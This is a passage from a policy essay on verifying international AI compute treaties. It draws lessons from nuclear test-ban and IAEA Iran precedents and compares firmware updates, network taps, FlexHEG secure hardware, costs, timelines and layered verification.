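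American officials said China had muffled the test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Liang cites a 2012 estimate that this makes an explosion in rock look 20 to 40 times smaller. At that rate, a 400-tonne test would look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes, well below the size the network is meant to identify.

Shared data therefore narrowed the dispute without settling it. Other governments could confirm that a seismic event had occurred without relying on Washington, and because the CTBTO had stated its detection limit, they could see why the records proved no more than that. An AI treaty body should likewise publish the smallest violation its checks can reliably identify. The test-ban treaty also includes ways to resolve disputed claims, but the parties cannot use them until the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications.

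Seismic waves reach Kazakhstan whether or not China cooperates, but a chip's report starts inside the host's building, where the host can block it. Seismic records also contain few commercial secrets, while a data centre's logs might reveal its customers or its military work. Treaty parties could all hold the random numbers, signed replies, response times and hashes, while only the neutral centre that re-runs sampled jobs would see the jobs' contents.

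### Iran's duty to explain

A verification body can also find a state in breach without proving the most serious suspicion against it. In 2019 and 2020 IAEA inspectors visited three undeclared sites in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at each, according to an IAEA (2025) report. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance. The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), rests on Iran's failure to cooperate and to give technically credible explanations for the particles. It also finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone into weapons, but it does not state that Iran was building a bomb.

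Iran had submitted its defence nine days earlier. In the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran argues that there is no evidence of diversion, that the case relies on forged documents and doubtful photographs from Israel, and that saboteurs probably contaminated the sites. Iran also complains that it first saw some of the allegations in the agency's report. The IAEA says it gave Iran detailed information when it first asked its questions. An AI treaty could avoid this dispute by requiring the accuser to file its evidence with a date.

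The Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). DW reports that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and that two of the 35 members did not vote. After six years of correspondence, and with physical samples as evidence, just over half of the Board's members voted in favor.

The duty to explain is worth copying. If a treaty obliged the host to account for every registered chip, B would be in breach as soon as it failed to account for the 400, and A would not have to show what those chips had computed. But uranium particles can stay at a site for years, whereas a GPU with wiped memory holds no trace of last month's work. Iran also had little power on the board it answered to. In an AI treaty, the accused might be the United States or China, and either could veto action by the UN Security Council.

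The Iranian case also shows that information lost during a break in monitoring may be impossible to recover. In June 2022 Iran removed the monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) later reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's centrifuge production and stocks and would not be able to restore it. After a similar gap at a data centre, inspectors could recount the chips and compare them with the register, but they could not recover the missing record of what the chips had done during the gap.

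An unbroken record of custody has to cover both the devices and the data. For the devices, both sides would log who installed, opened or repaired each one, and tamper-evident seals would support the log. For the data, each entry could include a hash of the entry before it, so that anyone who altered an old entry would have to alter every later one too. Several states would keep dated copies, which would still be good evidence if someone later broke the signature algorithm.

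### From an alarm to an accusation

A treaty needs steps between noticing an alarm and denouncing another government. Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. For the 400 silent chips they might work like this:

1. **Clarification.** A standing commission of experts from both sides asks B what happened. B says that a network switch failed and hands over the repair record.
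2. **Focused investigation.** Inspectors count the chips in that hall and check a larger sample than usual. The extra trouble also gives B a reason to maintain its network properly.
3. **More intrusive checks.** If some chips are missing, B lets named people look at records that normally only a program would examine.
4. **A precautionary pause.** B switches off some or all of its clusters while the investigation continues.
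5. **A partial penalty.** If the evidence stays ambiguous, the other parties impose part of the punishment, so that B cannot get away with one large violation by dividing it into many doubtful ones.

An 8 per cent chance of cheating justifies the first two steps but not the fourth, a pause, because eleven in twelve pauses would stop honest data centres at great expense. A pause makes more sense once a second, independent check has also failed. The exception is a site large enough to finish a forbidden run before inspectors arrive.

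B could refuse to cooperate at any step. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define refusal as a violation, so that B could not gain by staying silent. In return, B should receive all the readings that triggered the alarm, be able to test the landmark that produced them, and have its own experts present for the count. If B can produce 400 working chips with the right keys, that settles the question of missing chips, though inspectors might still ask what the chips did while they were not responding.

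### Whether states need shared proof at all

Some would say that this standard of evidence is too high, because governments act on their own intelligence. The United States left the INF Treaty on the judgement of its own agencies, despite Russia's denials. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the day after the IAEA vote, without waiting for the Security Council to take up the matter. If two rivals sign an AI treaty and the only penalty for cheating is that the other side drops its own limits, each needs to convince only itself that the other has cheated. Harack and colleagues add that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, so demanding proof that would satisfy everyone could rule out useful treaties.

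This is a fair objection to a very high standard of proof. It is strongest for a treaty between two powers and weaker when the response depends on other states. Cutting off chips and chipmaking equipment effectively would require cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and their governments would want more than an assurance from Washington. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of six layers of verification, but note that its results are harder for third parties to check.

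Intelligence agencies can also observe less about computing than they could about missiles. Satellites can find a large data centre, but Harack and colleagues judge unilateral methods to be of limited use for learning what a state computes. A spy or defector might know, but a government may be unwilling to reveal such a source. It could instead use the tip to choose which declared site to inspect. If the chips there failed a check that both sides had agreed on, the government could show the other parties that result and keep its source secret.

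## Building what is missing: add-on devices and new chips

Much of the equipment that could produce such evidence does not exist yet, including a secure compute meter, a working tap for a whole data centre and a neutral site for re-running jobs. Governments could fill these gaps by updating the firmware of chips in use, fitting separate devices in data centres, or having new functions designed into future chips. These routes differ in speed, cost and whom each government would have to trust.

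### Updating chips already in use

A firmware update is the quickest route because the hardware is already in place. It could add replies to location checks, usage licences or a log of the programs a chip loads. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, which could do these jobs with new firmware. Network cards and server-management modules also have reprogrammable processors. Companies other than Nvidia make some of these parts, so a project might not always need Nvidia's help.

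Every party would still have to trust whoever signs the update, and the update would be only as secure as the chip it runs on. On a chip without protection against voltage tampering, for example, an attacker with physical access could install unsigned firmware.

Software is even faster to build. In 2025, two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were working on using confidential computing to sign a record of how a developer trained a model. Such a record is harder to fake but, like other attestation, does not rule out undeclared training. *Technical Options* says these records might be good enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat them would be hard to hide. It suggests using them as a stopgap between rival states, backed by tamper evidence, extra sensors and intelligence work.

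### Taps and sensors that do not rely on the chip maker

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed for the edge of a data centre would hash this traffic for later checks, and neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had supplied:

1. A passive splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, diverts some of the light from a fibre. Both sides can inspect it.
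2. The verifier's own processor computes the hashes.
3. The hashes pass through a timing device that the host controls, so the verifier's processor cannot send secrets by varying the gaps between messages.
4. Another splitter gives the host a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The host computes the same hashes and checks that nothing else has left the building.
5. Where the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to one before seeing the other's, and the device combines them. Neither side can choose the result.

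The gateway has a serious leak that better hardware would not close. A checker that re-runs a job has to tolerate rounding differences, and a host could use them to hide about 0.1 bits of secret data in each token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would total 40 megabits a second. At that rate, the host could smuggle out the 800-gigabyte model described at the start in less than two days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is busy and that the host controls every answer. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable would shrink the leak, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published some.

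Taps between chips inside a cluster would show more but are harder to build. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unanswered questions about them, such as whether the light is still strong enough after a tap splits it and whether factories could make enough taps in time. It suggests starting with a demonstration on a cluster that only runs inference.

Current probes are much simpler, and the verifier can bring its own. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did almost as well when it used only one in 256 of its ten million readings per second. That is about 39,000 readings per second, roughly the rate of an ordinary audio recorder, so the electronics need not be expensive. Guarding the probes might be expensive, since Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator would probably need to monitor them on site continuously.

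Taps and probes can be fitted to any maker's chips, which matters for a treaty that covers Huawei's. The software that interprets the readings may not transfer as easily from one maker's chips to another's. Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson all worked with a single type of GPU, Nvidia's H200, so inspectors would need new recordings from Chinese chips before they could rely on the results.

### FlexHEG, part by part

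FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee) is a more ambitious design that could be added to existing chips or built into new ones. David Dalrymple came up with the idea, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned the three reports that develop it, of which *Technical Options* covers the engineering.

The **secure processor** checks what the accelerator does and signs the result. For example, it might certify that a training run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP without revealing the model. It can be small because it repeats only a random sample of the accelerator's calculations. The suggested target is enough computing power to check one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell chip.

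Its **link to the accelerator**, the interlock, is the only path by which data can enter or leave. The secure processor can therefore see which chips are working together without trusting the accelerator, which could be from any maker. The interlock also encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. The overhead depends on where the link sits. On an H100, encrypting traffic to the wider network would take the equivalent of about 0.5 per cent of the chip's computing power, compared with 3 per cent for the fast links between neighbouring GPUs and 11 per cent for traffic to and from memory. *Technical Options* guesses that developers would tolerate an extra 1 or 2 per cent in normal circumstances and 5 per cent if regulations required it.

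These figures favour the network card, which operators can also replace without touching the GPU. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security barrier between customers. But data that GPUs in the same server or rack exchange directly does not pass through a network card, so a single enclosure would have to surround them all. Ansari adds that nobody has published a measurement of how much such a processor would slow the chip by handling all its input and output.

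The **enclosure** keeps people away from the wiring. Its walls could contain a fine mesh of conductors whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. That could be enough for a tamper-evident enclosure. A tamper-responding one would also erase the secret keys or destroy the chip, perhaps by discharging a capacitor into it, and would run on a battery when the server is unplugged.

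A treaty that requires only reports does not need chips to self-destruct. *Technical Options* considers tamper evidence sufficient for verification and reserves permanent disablement for guarantees about a chip's future behavior. Tamper evidence alone is also easier for a host to accept, because a faulty sensor would trigger an inspection instead of destroying a $30,000 chip.

Repairs are difficult with any enclosure, since nobody should open it after sealing. A larger enclosure is easier to install but more likely to contain a broken GPU. At the replacement rate of about 0.45 per cent a year recorded at the American supercomputing centre, a sealed server with eight GPUs would have a 3.5 per cent chance of needing a replacement in a given year, and a sealed rack of 72 would have a 28 per cent chance. The operator could include spare GPUs and leave the broken ones inside. The enclosure also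 has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each B200, so it needs holes for air or pipes for liquid.

Sealed enclosures for cryptographic equipment have existed for decades. When *Technical Options* was written, IBM and a company called Private Machines sold four devices with the top rating under the US government's standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. According to the report, a state could probably defeat even the best devices, but the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost would determine whether a state could afford to alter the few hundred chips needed to exceed a low cap.

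An open design is meant to address the fear of backdoors. Engineers from any country could read the secure processor's plans and compare them with scans of chips picked at random. A more cautious version would use three processors from different manufacturers and act only when two agree. Publishing the plans of a small processor is more realistic than asking Nvidia to publish those of a whole GPU, but comparing them with physical chips would still require specialist equipment and several trusted laboratories.

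### How long it would take, and what it would cost

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. If manufacturing and installation took another year, the first protected clusters would be running within about three years of the project's start.

Later estimates are no shorter. In April 2025 *Technical Options* estimated that deployment by firmware or retrofit would take two to four years, provided integration was straightforward. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that several technical problems remain, and Ansari quotes its warning that high physical security "could take several years". A planner should therefore treat three years as a good outcome. *Technical Options* also set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, which now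 looks unachievable.

Building the functions into new chips would take longer. *Technical Options* estimates that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the transition would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate by Aarne and colleagues, in which development takes 18 months to four years and widespread use takes four more years.

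Even these dates may be too early for a treaty with a low cap. An H100 that is too slow for frontier work in 2031 will still perform as many operations per second as it does now, so the treaty's parties would have to destroy or guard the old chips, however good the new ones were.

The published budgets are small by the industry's standards. *Technical Options* describes a programme costing $10 million to $100 million. Its projects would take roughly 50 to 90 person-years in total, including up to 44 for the open processor and about 24 for a system that records computations. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes spending about $30 million over three years on a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Industry would then have to finish the product.

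These sums exclude installation. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, Cankaya wants a retrofitted system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits are $300 million and $30 million. Cankaya also wants installation to take weeks or months. These are design targets, not estimates from a working system.

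| | Firmware update | Separate devices | New chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it could verify | Identity, rough location, perhaps the programs loaded | Traffic and power use; with FlexHEG, also compute totals and links between chips | All of these except power use at the cable |
| Who must trust whom | Everyone trusts the firmware's signer and the existing chip | Each side trusts its own devices and the guarding of the site | Everyone trusts the design and the factories |
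| Time | Six months for usage licences (Petrie); 2–4 years for FlexHEG functions (*Technical Options*) | A few months for a demonstration gateway (Cankaya and colleagues); under 2 years to design and test FlexHEG (Scher and Thiergart), or 2–4 years to deploy it (*Technical Options*) | 3.7–7.9 years (*Technical Options*); 5.5–8 years (Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari) |
| Cost | Landmark servers for location checks, up to $12.5 million a year (IAPS) | FlexHEG development, $30 million (IFP) or $10–100 million (*Technical Options*); installation target, 1–10% of hardware cost (Cankaya) | Under 1% of an H100's area for licence-checking circuits (Ansari, on a design by Petrie); design costs extra |
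| Readiness | Location check demonstrated on H100s | Probes tested on single GPUs; gateway not yet built | Secure metering still needs research (Ansari) |

### Six layers, and what they have in common

If each of these mechanisms is likely to have a flaw, a treaty should not depend on just one of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues intend each layer, once complete, to be able to verify compliance on its own. They place FlexHEG in the network-tap layer because it mainly monitors the data going in and out.

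If the chips, the taps and the sensors each missed 30 per cent of violations and failed independently, all three would miss the same violation only 2.7 per cent of the time. If someone stole Nvidia's signing keys, the chip reports would be worthless, but the taps and sensors together would still miss only 9 per cent of violations.

The layers are not fully independent, though. The strongest versions of the tap and sensor layers both send their data to a trusted cluster for analysis. A state that corrupted this cluster could defeat both layers, and in the example the chance of missing a violation would rise back to 30 per cent. The two layers might also share guards. A planner should list what each layer relies on, including people and buildings, and use separate clusters or inspection teams where possible.

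Baker and colleagues based their proposal on the literature and 18 expert interviews, not on a working system. They expect states could probably get round the chips, taps and sensors until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are available now, so verification would at first have to rely on them more than their place at the end of the list suggests.

### Prototypes and programmes in 2025 and 2026

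Current probes have the best published results. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson obtained them on H200 hardware hosted by Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm. *Technical Options* reports that an early FlexHEG prototype also used detailed power measurements, but it gives no test results for the prototype.

There is less to report on network taps. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of their gateway in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much. They have good reason to think hardware could keep up, since other engineers have built traffic-cleaning devices that run at 100 gigabits a second, but the complete gateway still has to be built and tested against attacks. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months,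 with parts costing less than the team's time.

Amodo is building something closer to a full system. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, its pilot combines network taps on a rack of H200s with a method for re-running the recorded inference and comparing the answers. The firm is also working on hashing network packets and on wiping a chip's memory.

Amodo has also reviewed the field's progress, and Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises the results. The algorithms have advanced a good deal. Amodo rated several other areas as not on track: the security of the servers that re-run jobs, the reporting of results, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits. No one had begun trying to break the re-running method. Lucid Computing, which also develops verification technology, plans a European test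 site where attackers would try to defeat different combinations of evidence, to find out which combinations withstand attack and what they cost.

These projects are useful but tiny compared with the task, since a rack usually holds a few dozen GPUs and a treaty might cover millions. The larger sums in *Technical Options* and IFP's essay are only proposals, so a government that expects to need this equipment should not assume someone else is paying for it.

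### Which to build first

People who want to extend on-chip features can point to those that already exist. Current Nvidia GPUs include signed firmware and confidential computing because cloud customers want them, so some of the cost is already paid. A function built into the chip goes with it to every customer and needs no guard. It can also have access to more information than an outside device, and Baker and colleagues think it could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. IFP's essay argues that methods not based in hardware are too easy to tamper with. For treaties, Ansari prefers enclosed secure processors to the counters in existing chips.

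Cankaya and colleagues would start with devices outside the chip, such as taps and splitters. New AI chips take years to arrive, and even then a government could not be sure that a rival had not sabotaged them in the factory. They cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others that concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker, and that many flaws could not be repaired after delivery. Taps and splitters are simpler to inspect. Each side can also build its own processors for them, which it cannot realistically do for the other side's GPUs.

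Cankaya's plan is weakest on guarding, because somebody would have to watch continuously who enters the data centre, what they touch and how the taps are wired, and check the servers for hidden radio or sound signals. A treaty built on declared facilities needs inspectors and cameras there anyway, so the extra guarding may not cost much, though supporters of on-chip features could fairly say that it will never work for thousands of small sites. An export agency has no such on-site access to most of its customers, so for BIS a signed reply from the chip is still the better investment.

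The two camps disagree mainly about what to fund first. Of the eight treaty proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, four include on-chip verification, and the same four include off-chip devices. For a treaty between rivals, off-chip devices should come first because they can cover the chips that both sides already own. But work on new chips has to start at the same time because it takes longest. Ansari warns that hardware rules are easier to introduce today because few factories make advanced chips, and that this advantage may fade in about the time it takes to develop the new chips.

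### What to do with 12 months, three years or a chip generation

A planner with 12 months should use seals, cameras, a chip count and protected channels for whistleblowers, which need no new technology. Nvidia could enable chips already in use to reply to location checks, and could publish more of its firmware. Engineers from both sides could attach electrical-current probes to a few hundred GPUs, including Huawei's, and record how often permitted work sets off an alarm. A small team could build the demonstration gateway and hire attackers to try to defeat it. None of this would support a low cap on training compute by the end of the year, so an agreement signed then should rely mainly on inspectors and on switching off any hardware they cannot check.

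With **three years**, the parties could fit gateways at their largest declared facilities, starting with those that only run inference, and build a small neutral centre for re-running jobs. They could also fund a FlexHEG network card in a tamper-evident enclosure, which might be ready for a trial by then, but the treaty should not depend on it. If attackers keep defeating the card's protections, the money would be better spent on more inspectors.

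A planner with a **full chip generation**, about four to eight years, can ask for features that nobody can add later: an open secure processor, start-up code that requires both sides' signatures, support for more than one signature algorithm, signed sensor readings, and a protected log of loaded programs. Chinese and American manufacturers would both have to include them. The requirements should reach chip designers in the first year, before the gateway trials end, because a feature that misses one design may have to wait for the next. The parties should keep the taps and probes in place until the last old chip has been destroyed.
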